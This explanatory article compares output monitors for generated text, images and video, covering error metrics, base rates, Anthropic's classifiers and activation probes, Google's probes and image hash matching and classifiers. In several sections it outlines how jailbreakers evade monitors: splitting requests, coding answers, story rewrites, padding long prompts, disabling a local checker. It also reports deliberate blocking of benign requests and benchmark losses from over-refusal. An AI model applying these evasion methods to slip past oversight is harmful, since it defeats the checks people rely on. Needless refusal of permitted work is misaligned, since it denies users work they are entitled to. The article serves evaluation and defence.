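# Output monitors for generated images, audio and video, compared with monitors for text

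## What is an output monitor, and how are its errors counted?

Generative AI models produce text, pictures, speech, music or video in response to a user's request, and the companies that run them set rules about what people may make. For example, the policies in OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), which covers the company's video app, forbid sexualizing minors, scams that rely on impersonation, and using another person's likeness without permission. An output monitor is a system separate from the generator that inspects what the generator has produced and can block it, interrupt it or flag it for review. The monitor is usually a machine-learning model too. It scores how likely an item is to break the rules, and the service acts if the score is high enough.

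*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models while they run, uses a broader term, output filtering, for a layer between model and user that blocks or modifies content that breaches documented policy. Output filtering includes a model checking its own work. The term "output monitor" excludes this, because a trick that works on a generator may well work on the same model when it checks its own output. Modifying content is an alternative to blocking it, at least for pictures. The chipmaker NVIDIA, in documentation quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), describes a last stage for its Cosmos video model in which a classifier blocks harmful footage and a filter blurs faces.

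### Where the checks sit

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes what happens when someone uploads a photograph to ChatGPT and asks for an edited version. Text classifiers first score the request, and the service refuses it if they find that it breaches the provider's content policy. If the request passes, a second model inspects everything that is about to go into the image generator, including the uploaded photograph. Both checks are prompt filters, meaning they run before generation starts. The second model also inspects the generated picture before the user sees anything, and if it finds a violation, the user gets no picture.

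There is one more point at which a check can sit, and it comes after delivery. For biological risks, OpenAI combines automated systems with human reviewers who look for continuing patterns of misuse, using the image monitor's verdicts as one of their signals, and it suspends some of the accounts they find. Account review comes too late to stop any single picture. Its advantage is that it can pick out a user whose forty requests each looked acceptable alone. (Images 2.0 is no longer the newest version. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a safety system on the same foundations, and a 2.6 has followed.)

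Text services often add a check during generation because users read the start of a chatbot's streamed answer while the model is still producing the rest. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic classifier that first assesses the prompt alone and then evaluates the answer in batches as the model produces it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes two versions of a monitor, one that classifies whole prompts and responses and another that scores each small piece of text as it appears. For Sora 2, OpenAI checks the output only after the video is finished.

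A prompt filter saves compute by blocking a request before the service generates something it would discard. But it has to predict the result from the request, and an innocent-looking request can produce a picture that violates policy. An output monitor checks the picture itself.

### The generator's own refusals

A monitor is separate from the refusals that a chatbot gives by itself, though people often confuse the two. Developers train those refusals into the generator. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that OpenAI traditionally taught its models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. They argue for training aimed at the safety of the answer instead, so that a model can help with the harmless part of a request. Both approaches train the generator itself, so a user can defeat either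 one with a prompt that makes the generator comply. The monitor is trained separately and can still block the output.

Measurements can also separate the generator's effect from the monitor's. OpenAI tested Images 2.0 on prompts it had written to provoke violations. In the standard mode, 22.0% of the resulting images violated policy before any monitor acted. The figure was 6.7% in the "thinking" mode, where the model reasons before it generates an image and has been trained to turn bad requests into safe ones. This reduction comes from the generator and should not be counted as an effect of the monitor.

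### Harm, identity and origin

A service's operators may want to know whether content is harmful, whose voice or face it contains, or which system made it, and each question requires different evidence.

A monitor needs the item and a policy to judge harm, and often the surrounding conversation. Judging identity also requires something to compare the item with, such as a recording of the person, and the service needs to know whether that person consented to the use of their likeness. The US National Science and Technology Council's *Biometrics Glossary* (2006) distinguishes verification, which tests one claim ("this is John's voice"), from identification, which searches a database for a match. Identification is harder when the person may not be in the database. At launch, Sora 2 blocked videos of real people unless they had opted in through a consent feature, so even a harmless clip of a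 stranger waving could break the rules.

Signed metadata, watermarks or the provider's own records can establish a file's origin. The provider already knows the origin when it generates the file, so checking it becomes useful later, when the file turns up on another website. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) point out in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* that metadata can disappear when someone re-encodes a file or captures the screen, and that even intact metadata establishes origin but not intent. Plenty of synthetic video is harmless, and someone can use a real photograph for fraud.

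### Counting the errors

Any monitor that gives a yes-or-no verdict can err by missing a violative item or by flagging an acceptable one. Recall is the share of violative items that the monitor catches, and the miss rate is the share it lets through, or one minus recall. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable items that the monitor flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are violative.

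Companies use other names for some of these measures. In the Sora 2 card, "not_unsafe" is recall, and "not_overrefuse" is the share of harmless content that is not blocked, or one minus the false positive rate. All of the measures also depend on a judgement of what counts as violative. For Images 2.0, OpenAI used the consensus of ten judgements by an automated grader, so any item the consensus mislabels is also counted wrongly in the published recall.

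When a service has several checks, their recalls cannot simply be added, because the checks may catch some of the same items. If a prompt filter would catch 70 of 100 violative items and an output monitor 85, with 60 caught by both, together they catch 70 + 85 − 60 = 95. The share of all outputs that are violative and reach users also depends on how common violative outputs are, since it equals the share of outputs that are violative multiplied by the miss rate. In OpenAI's test, the combined checks missed 12.5% of violative images in thinking mode and 3.9% in standard mode, but there were fewer violative images in thinking mode, so slightly under 1% of all images were violative and got through in either mode.

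The threshold is the score above which a monitor acts. Lowering it catches more violations but also flags more innocent items, so a recall figure is close to useless without its false positive rate. Google's *Classification*, a lesson in its machine-learning course, recommends accepting lower recall to reduce false alarms when they do serious harm. Developers often set the false alarm rate first and then measure recall. Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that their classifiers would refuse 0.1% of exchanges in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares text monitors with each one set to flag at most 5% of safe items. Two of them had nearly identical scores on F1, a common average of precision and recall, but at the 5% limit one caught 78.6% of harmful requests and the other 46.6%.

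A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen violative item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUC measures only the ranking, so a service with a perfect AUC can still make errors if its threshold is badly placed. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, found this in a commercial text-safety service. Its risk score for gambling harm separated harmful from harmless English messages perfectly (AUC 1.000), but the action it recommended missed 14.4% of the harmful ones.

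Researchers who work on voices and faces favour the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false accepts (the system matches a sample to the wrong person) and false rejects (it fails to match someone to their own sample) are equally common. A lower rate is better. The National Science and Technology Council warns that most working systems do not operate at that threshold, so the rate is useful mainly for comparing systems. A false accept can be either a miss or a false positive for a monitor, depending on how the service uses matches. If the service permits only one approved voice, a false accept lets an unauthorized voice through, which is a miss. If it blocks any voice that matches a list of protected people, a false accept blocks the voice of someone who isn't on the list, which is a false positive.

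### Why most alarms can be false

Precision depends on something outside the monitor, namely the base rate: the share of all items in real traffic that are violative. Take N items with base rate b, and a monitor with recall r and false positive rate f. There are bN violative items, and the monitor catches rbN of them. There are (1 − b)N acceptable items, and it wrongly flags f(1 − b)N. Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags, and N cancels:

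precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Suppose a monitor has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and one item in 1,000 is violative. Out of 100,000 items, 100 are violative and the monitor catches 95. It also flags 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999. So 95 of its 1,094 flags are correct, a precision of about 9%. The monitor raises more than ten false alarms for every violative item it catches, even though it classifies about 99% of all items correctly.

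Raising recall would barely improve precision, which would still be about 9% even if the monitor caught all 100 violations. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise precision to 49%. The table gives the same monitor's precision at other base rates, with recall fixed at 95%.

| Base rate | Precision at 1% false positives | Precision at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 99% |
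| 1 in 100 | 49% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9% |

The problem is much older than generative AI. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calculated its effect on software that detects break-ins to computer networks. He assumed a million log entries a day, of which 20 came from intruders. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would bother to check them. Ho and colleagues get similar results for deepfake fraud. A defence that stops 90% of attacks and lets 99% of legitimate calls proceed has a precision of 47.6% when one call in 100 is an attack and 0.9% when one in 10,000 is, although its AUC is the same in both cases.

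Test sets are usually about half violative, so precision measured on them is higher than it would be at a lower base rate. On Tuzhykov's English messages about social engineering (manipulating people into giving up money or access), 95.7% of the flags were correct. With the same recall and false positive rate but a base rate of 1 in 100, precision drops to about 18%. Tuzhykov's cautious bound, which allows for the small sample, is 8.3%. In three of the six categories, the service flagged none of the harmless English messages, but each category had little more than a hundred of them, so the true false positive rate could still have been around 3%.

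Test sets can also understate a monitor's performance. Many contain deliberately tricky harmless items, and Ho and colleagues note that a monitor may do better on ordinary traffic. The base rate is rarely known accurately, so they recommend reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates.

Low precision matters less if a flag only triggers another check. In a cascade, a monitor that uses little compute screens everything and passes the doubtful items to one that uses more. The second monitor works at a far higher base rate. In the invented case, it would receive 1,094 items, 95 of them violative. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would flag about 90 violative items and 10 acceptable ones, for a precision of 90%. Recall would fall from 95% to about 90%. Precision is probably lower with real monitors, since the two are likely to misjudge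 the same items.

### Four kinds of signal

The method of counting errors is the same for every medium, but the monitor's input is very different. Text is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Language models typically produce tokens in order, so a monitor can start checking an answer before the model has finished it, although an answer that looks harmless at first may become harmful later.

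A digital image is a grid of pixels, each stored as a few numbers for colour. A single pixel has no meaning on its own, and an image has no set reading order as text does. Images can also contain writing, so an image monitor may need to recognise text. Audio is a waveform, a record of air pressure sampled thousands of times a second. It contains the words, the speaker's voice, the tone and any music, most of which is lost in a transcript except the words.

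A video is a series of frames, usually with a soundtrack, so a violation can occur in a single frame, in movement across frames that each look fine, or in the pairing of an ordinary picture with particular words. OpenAI's monitors for Sora 2 work on frames, written scene descriptions and audio transcripts, which reduces much of video monitoring to monitoring images and text.

A video monitor's error rate per clip differs from its error rate per frame, because each clip contains many frames. A ten-second clip at 24 frames a second has 240. If a monitor wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless frames, independently, and one flagged frame were enough to block a clip, it would block 21% of harmless clips. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the errors would cluster and the real figure would be lower. Text monitors that score every token have the same problem. Cunningham and colleagues use a probe, a small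 classifier that reads the generator's internal activations. During training, they average its scores over a run of neighbouring tokens so that one stray high score does not cause a whole answer to be flagged.

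## How do monitors for generated text work?

Some of the best-documented text monitors are those Anthropic runs on Claude, its family of language models. They were first built to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Attackers try to get such help with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on most questions in a subject. Building a weapon takes many steps, so an amateur needs a jailbreak that keeps working from one step to the next.

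### Training a classifier on a written policy

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted content. On chemical weapons, for example, it permits explaining the properties of household chemicals but not how to purify restricted ones. A language model that has not been trained to refuse then writes questions for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers translate and paraphrase these examples, wrap them in known jailbreaks and have a model invent new attacks. They add ordinary harmless text and train a language model to classify the combined set. The permitted categories are meant to limit false alarms, since a classifier trained only on dangerous chemistry might well flag all chemistry.

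To change the policy, a company edits the list, generates new data and retrains. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then rewrote the constitution with detailed exceptions for benign uses. In its tests, blocks on biology questions fell by about 85%. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and ambiguous research, but it doesn't give miss rates from before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell how much recall fell.

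The 2025 system used one classifier to check the prompt and another to monitor the answer as it streamed. At each token, the second classifier estimated whether the complete answer would be harmful, and it stopped the stream if the estimate crossed a threshold. The system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts that the researchers had kept out of training, compared with 14% for the model alone. It needed 23.7% more compute and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

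Sharma and colleagues had also invited 405 people to attack an earlier, stricter prototype. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours, nobody got it to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One reported attack seemed to succeed, but only because a software error let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. According to Anthropic, a further bounty programme produced one universal jailbreak.

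### Judging the answer together with the question

Cunningham and colleagues found two main ways around the 2025 design. Some attackers split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, scattered them through a long prompt and had the model reassemble them. Others had the model disguise its answer, for instance by replacing the names of chemicals with innocent words.

Disguised answers can get past a monitor that is given only the answer, because it must score the same text the same way whatever the question was. The same passage could be a recipe in reply to one question and coded instructions in reply to another. The monitor must block both or allow both, and either choice is wrong in one of the two cases. More training won't help, because only the prompt distinguishes them. The 2025 system also had a classifier for prompts, but it had to decide before there was an answer.

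Disguising a model's output to evade a monitor also makes its answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and it answered 74.2% correctly. Under two attacks that broke up the question and disguised the answer, it scored 32.3% and 49%. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the first attack left the model useless for most purposes. The second preserved much more of its ability, and the researchers expect attackers to find disguises that do less damage. Neither attack used a code that makes sense only alongside the prompt, so the test doesn't measure how much that kind of disguise reduces accuracy.

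The researchers addressed this with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer as it is generated, together with the prompt. It needed no special training because they ran their existing prompt classifier, built on the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, on the answer as well. Monitoring then took about 50% more compute, because the old output classifier had been a smaller model.

To compare versions, Anthropic offered testers bounties of up to $35,000 for attacks on eight weapons questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single attack got more than five of the eight answered with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries to a rebuilt version of the old two-classifier system (0.0187 per thousand) and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier (0.0089 per thousand). The rate halved, but the counts are so small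 that if the two systems were equally easy to break, a gap at least this large in the new one's favour would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

### The two-stage cascade

Running a large exchange classifier on every conversation takes a lot of compute, so the next version was a cascade. The first-stage classifier was about a third the size of the second, and its threshold was low enough to catch the vast majority of known attacks. It sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage.

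If the second classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, although newer models and better engineering in the second stage would have cut compute threefold without a cascade.

Testers found 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, or 0.0088 per thousand, so the system that used less compute was about as hard to break. No attack from the bounty programme got all eight questions answered. But experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools, so a determined attacker can do more than the bounty results show.

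### A probe on the generator's activations

With most of the cost in the first stage, Cunningham and colleagues looked for something cheaper to put there. A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in every layer of its network for every token, and normally discards them after use. A linear probe turns them into a probability of harm:

p_t = σ(Wᵀψ_t + b)

Here ψ_t is the list of activations from all layers at token t, joined end to end. W is an equally long list of weights learned in training, and Wᵀψ_t is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. The constant b is also learned and is unrelated to the base rate. The total, Wᵀψ_t + b, is called a logit and can be any number. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts it to a value between 0 and 1. This value, p_t, is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful, given everything up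 to token t.

A probe takes very little computing. The researchers estimate that a probe for Gemma 3, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, roughly 20,000 times as many.

In training, the researchers apply the averaging mentioned earlier to the logits, replacing each token's logit with the mean over the latest M tokens. An M of about 16 worked best. For example, if one token has a logit of 8 and the 15 before it have logits of −2, the mean is about −1.4, which gives a probability of 20%, compared with 99.97% for that token alone. In live use, they use a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because the service then has to store only one number.

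Training labels caused another difficulty. Each label covers a whole exchange, but the probe needs a verdict at every token. Take two answers that open with the same harmless paragraph, after which one turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% on the shared paragraph, because half of the examples containing it carry a harmful label. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting the error at each token:

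w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s/τ)

In this formula, z̄_t is the averaged logit at token t, the sum runs over all scored tokens s in the exchange, and τ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. Low-scoring tokens get almost no weight, so the probe can score the opening paragraph as harmless without penalty. A high score in a harmless answer gets a large weight and is penalized heavily, which suits streaming because a single alarm ends the answer.

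The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system. When the probe's threshold was set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe performed better than the cascade's first-stage classifier and almost as well as its second. However, it flagged more benign scientific requests.

### Combining the probe with a classifier

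The probe also tends to make different mistakes from a classifier that works on the text. Cunningham and colleagues found that its scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with an external classifier's did much better than either alone, while averaging the scores of the two external classifiers helped only a little.

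The final system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe scores every exchange during generation and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the decision rests on a weighted sum of the two logits:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

If the probe's logit were 2 and the classifier's −4, the result would be 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7. This is below a threshold of zero, so the answer would continue. The table compares the four versions.

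| Version | Compute, relative to the rebuilt 2025 design | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is in compute. The final system uses less than one-fortieth of the compute that the exchange classifier uses alone, and Anthropic puts the added compute at roughly 1% when the system guards Claude Opus 4.

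I would be more careful with the refusal rate, which the company says fell 87%, from 0.38% in the 2025 system to 0.05%.

When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for their comparison, it refused only 0.073% of traffic. Most of the fall in the refusal rate therefore seems to have come before the exchange classifier, the cascade or the probe was added, and both intermediate versions refused less than the final one. The refusal rate includes both correct blocks and false alarms, so it sets an upper limit on the false alarm rate but doesn't measure precision.

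The evidence on robustness is weaker than it appears in the table. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability. With only one found, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.0001 to 0.03 per thousand, a range that includes the old design's 0.019. Pooling the three versions that judge question and answer together gives 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in their favour less than 5% of the time. The campaigns also differed, as testers of the last two versions got sample questions with marking guides, higher rewards and four new target questions.

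These rates measure successful strategies per attempt, and many of the attempts would have failed without any monitor, so none of the rates is a miss rate.

### Long prompts and the trouble with averaging

Google DeepMind has also deployed probes on its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested them on requests for help with cyberattacks. The paper studied only prompts, so these are prompt filters, but it reports both kinds of error and shows where probes fail. The table compares an ordinary language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) instructed to classify prompts, a simple probe that averages over the whole prompt, and the probe the researchers selected for further experiments.

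| Test | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Averaging probe | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 0.3% | 1.05% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 14.1% | 11.4% | 6.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 6.1% | 99.1% | 3.0% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 20.7% | 47.6% | 42.5% |

The averaging probe missed nearly every attack in a long prompt because the harmless text outweighed the attack in the average. A 50-token request makes up less than 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt. The selected probe takes weighted averages over windows of 10 tokens and uses the highest one. One variant that dropped averaging altogether and relied on the highest-scoring single tokens missed none of the attacks in long prompts, but it flagged 44% of harmless long prompts.

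Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade, but with a different rule from Anthropic's. Their probe's score is final when it is very low or very high, and only the prompts in between go to the language model. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash brought the overall error below that of either monitor alone, and a cascade could beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The margins of error were wide, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

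Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool than other monitors, because an attacker can't easily manipulate a model's internal activations. Google's results offer little support for this claim, since rewriting an attack as a story got it past the selected probe about twice as often as past Flash. Anthropic trained its probe differently, so the claim may still hold for it.

### Labels for single words

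Academic researchers have also built streaming monitors. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, address the tendency of monitors trained only on complete answers to react late when judging partial ones. Training a monitor on partial answers requires labels for individual words, and few such labels exist. The researchers had a language model mark the harmful sentences in about 29,000 prompt-and-answer pairs, then labelled every noun, verb and adjective in those sentences as harmful. This method is crude, but they found it more reliable than the two others they tried.

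One monitor scores each token as it arrives and stops the answer once it flags a set number as harmful. It reached a macro F1 (the F1 score averaged over the harmful and harmless classes) above 0.95 using, on average, the first 18% of an answer.

That is early, but the prompts may have made the task easier. Nearly all the harmful answers in the dataset follow harmful prompts, and the monitor has access to the prompt. Labeling every answer to a harmful prompt as harmful would be correct for 79% of the pairs, without reading the answers. About 44% of the answers are harmful, far more than in ordinary traffic. F1 also does not reflect the false positive rate, as the comparison in *Iris Content Guard* showed.

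### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Writing a policy for cybersecurity is harder than writing one for weapons chemistry, because attackers and defenders ask many of the same questions. In July 2026 Anthropic published the four categories that Fable 5's classifiers learn to separate. Ransomware is a prohibited use, and penetration testing, where professionals attack a system to find its weaknesses, is a high-risk dual use. The classifiers should block both. Scanning publicly accessible systems is a low-risk dual use, and debugging is benign.

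Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" in which the company blocks a large fraction of low-risk requests, even though it expects to allow many of them. The blocking threshold is so low that a request has to look clearly safe to pass. This deliberately produces some false positives so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only material that was probably harmless.

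When a classifier triggers, a weaker model answers in place of Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that this affected under 5% of sessions at launch. That figure is not directly comparable with the 0.05% above, because a session can contain many exchanges and the new classifiers cover far more subjects with a much wider margin.

Monitors affect some users much more than the average user. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56% in independent testing affected by its safeguards. On another test, Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the weaker model passed 17.6% of the tasks diverted to it. The combined pass rate of 22.0% implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of tasks.

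The wide margin did not stop every bypass. Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but produces more false positives in routine coding. An external bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. By the release of Fable 5.1, Anthropic had reduced false positives below Fable 5's level at launch, but the classifiers still triggered more readily than those on its Opus 5 model.

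OpenAI combines similar components. Cunningham and colleagues describe its earlier two-tier monitor, in which a fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns a dangerous subject such as biology and a second one, which uses more compute, then judges the content. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company introduced classifiers on activations with GPT-5.6. It also reports that the Astra model's refusal rate on cyber jailbreak tests was 91.5%, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but credits the improvement to training the model itself. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also exclude the production classifiers, so their scores don't measure a monitor's recall.

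## How do image services check a picture before showing it?

ChatGPT doesn't show a picture until a monitor has checked it. An image service can compare a picture with a list of known illegal images, score it with a trained classifier, or have a model reason about it in words. OpenAI uses all three methods somewhere in its products, since each fails on cases that another can handle.

### Matching known abuse images

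Hash matching is the oldest of these methods and is mainly used to detect child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Possessing such images is a crime in most countries, so a company can't keep a library of them to compare with new files. Instead, organisations such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) give companies lists that contain no pictures, only hashes, which are short codes that software computes from files.

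The hashing tools listed in OpenAI's developer guide *Build with child safety in mind* include Meta's PDQ. PDQ shrinks a picture to a 64-by-64 greyscale version and measures how strongly 256 broad patterns of light and dark appear in it. It records a 1 for each pattern whose strength is above the median for that picture and a 0 for each of the others, giving a 256-bit code. Resizing or recompressing a photograph alters its fine detail far more than its broad patterns, so a copy gets nearly the same code as the original.

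The software measures the distance between two pictures by counting how many of their 256 hash bits differ. Unrelated pictures differ in about 128 bits, and a common rule treats 31 or fewer as a match. The moderation company Hive returns this kind of distance with every match, according to its *CSAM Detection* documentation, so a customer can tell an exact copy from an altered one.

Hash matching works only if someone has already found the image, reviewed it and added its hash to a list, so a newly generated picture has no entry. *What is AI-Generated CSAM?* (2026), by the detection-tool supplier Safer by Thorn, describes hash matching as highly effective for known material and ineffective for new images. Allowing a greater distance between hashes wouldn't help much, because the hash of a new abuse image may be no closer to the listed ones than the hash of a holiday snapshot is.

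Hash matching therefore does little as an output monitor, but it still works on uploads. OpenAI compares files with hashes from its own child safety team and from a library vetted by Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit. That can stop someone from uploading a known abuse image and asking for a variation on it. NCMEC also offers a list for AI-generated abuse images, so services can catch an image that is still circulating after it was first found. But the list will always lag behind new images. The IWF (Internet Watch Foundation), a British charity that finds and removes such material, found more AI-made abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

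### Classifiers on image embeddings

A monitor has to assess a previously unseen picture by its content. Many classifiers start from an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the picture. The network learns to give similar embeddings to pictures with similar content, even when their pixels have little in common. Two photographs of different dogs on different beaches would have fairly similar embeddings, even though their hashes would be very different.

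The classifier in Hive's *CSAM Detection*, which the company built with Thorn, takes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image. Hive computes the embedding and permanently deletes the original file before running the classifier, so it never stores illegal images. The classifier gives each class a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the scores add up to 1.

An early and much-studied example came with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download from August 2022. Its safety checker used CLIP, an OpenAI network that gives embeddings to both pictures and text, so that a photograph of a dog ends up near the word "dog". The checker compared the embedding u of each generated picture with the stored embeddings v of 17 forbidden concepts by computing their cosine similarity:

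cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |u| and |v| are the lengths of the two lists treated as arrows. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Each concept had its own threshold, and if the picture's score exceeded any of them, the user got a black square. The checker also had three "special care" concepts relating to children. If a picture came close to one of these, the checker applied slightly stricter thresholds for the other 17 concepts.

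The developers released the concepts only as numbers, without the words behind them. Rando, Paleka and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022), worked out the words by embedding a large vocabulary and looking for matches. All 17 concepts concerned sexual content, so the checker did not check for violence or gore. The researchers could also get a sexual picture past it by adding a lot of unrelated detail to the prompt, which moved the picture's embedding away from the forbidden concept. Google's averaging probe had much the same weakness with long prompts. The checker also ran on the user's own computer, so anyone who could edit a little code could switch it off.

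Later classifiers learn from labelled examples instead of relying on a short list of concepts. OpenAI announced one for CSAM on 16 November 2026 in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, and vetted organisations can use it for free. It also gives a separate signal for whether an image may be AI-generated. Investigators want that signal because they are searching for children in immediate danger, and synthetic images add to the images they must review. The signal alone can't rule out a real victim, since a generated image may show a real child.

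Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that, on images uploaded by users, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding roughly as many abusive ones. If the number of correct flags stays the same while total flags fall to 52%, precision rises by a factor of about 1.9 (1/0.52), consistent with OpenAI's statement that a flagged image was about twice as likely to contain abuse. Recall can't be calculated from this comparison because it doesn't count the abusive images that both tools missed.

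Three companies that tried the classifier early measured different things. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new CSAM, which is a measure of precision. SafetyKit found that it detected 90% of cases involving sexualised drawings or animations of children, which is a measure of recall for one kind of material. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a rate that depends on the company's rules for bans as well as on the classifier.

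Even these partial figures are unusual. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, write that platforms have relied on "fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers" to find new abuse images, and that their makers have been reluctant to publish evidence of how well the classifiers work. OpenAI released its classifier with a model card, a document describing a model's data, tests and known limitations.

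### Models that reason about a policy

A classifier with a fixed set of classes has trouble with rules that depend on context. A bare chest might be acceptable in a medical diagram but forbidden in an edited photograph of a colleague. The newest image monitors are multimodal language models, which take in pictures as well as text. They are reasoning monitors, meaning they work through a written policy before deciding.

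OpenAI adopted the approach when it gave ChatGPT a new image generator in March 2025. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes a generator that could produce photorealistic pictures, transform uploaded ones and reliably include text, which meant there was much more to check. A user in the forum thread *Multimodal / Vision Safety Alignment* quotes the launch announcement, in which OpenAI said it had trained a reasoning model to work "directly from human-written and interpretable safety specifications" and used it on both input text and output images. The same user complained that the monitor and the chatbot were inconsistent, because ChatGPT objected to a picture of children juggling live grenades but the system would still produce one.

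ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, uses a reasoning monitor to check both the generator's inputs and its finished pictures. The monitor covers every policy area, including gore and political deepfakes.

### What each layer catches

OpenAI's test of Images 2.0 is valuable because the company published counts for each layer. OpenAI generated every picture first. For each picture its grader judged a violation, it then determined whether the prompt layer (the text classifiers) would have stopped the request and whether the image layer (the reasoning monitor) would have stopped the picture. The table gives OpenAI's counts, except for the row for images caught by both layers, which is calculated from the other rows.

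| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violative images | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the image layer | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt layer | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by both | 469 (68.5%) | 173 (37.3%) |
| Caught by at least one | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

Thinking mode has more images because OpenAI ran the same prompts again after the first run produced too few violative ones.

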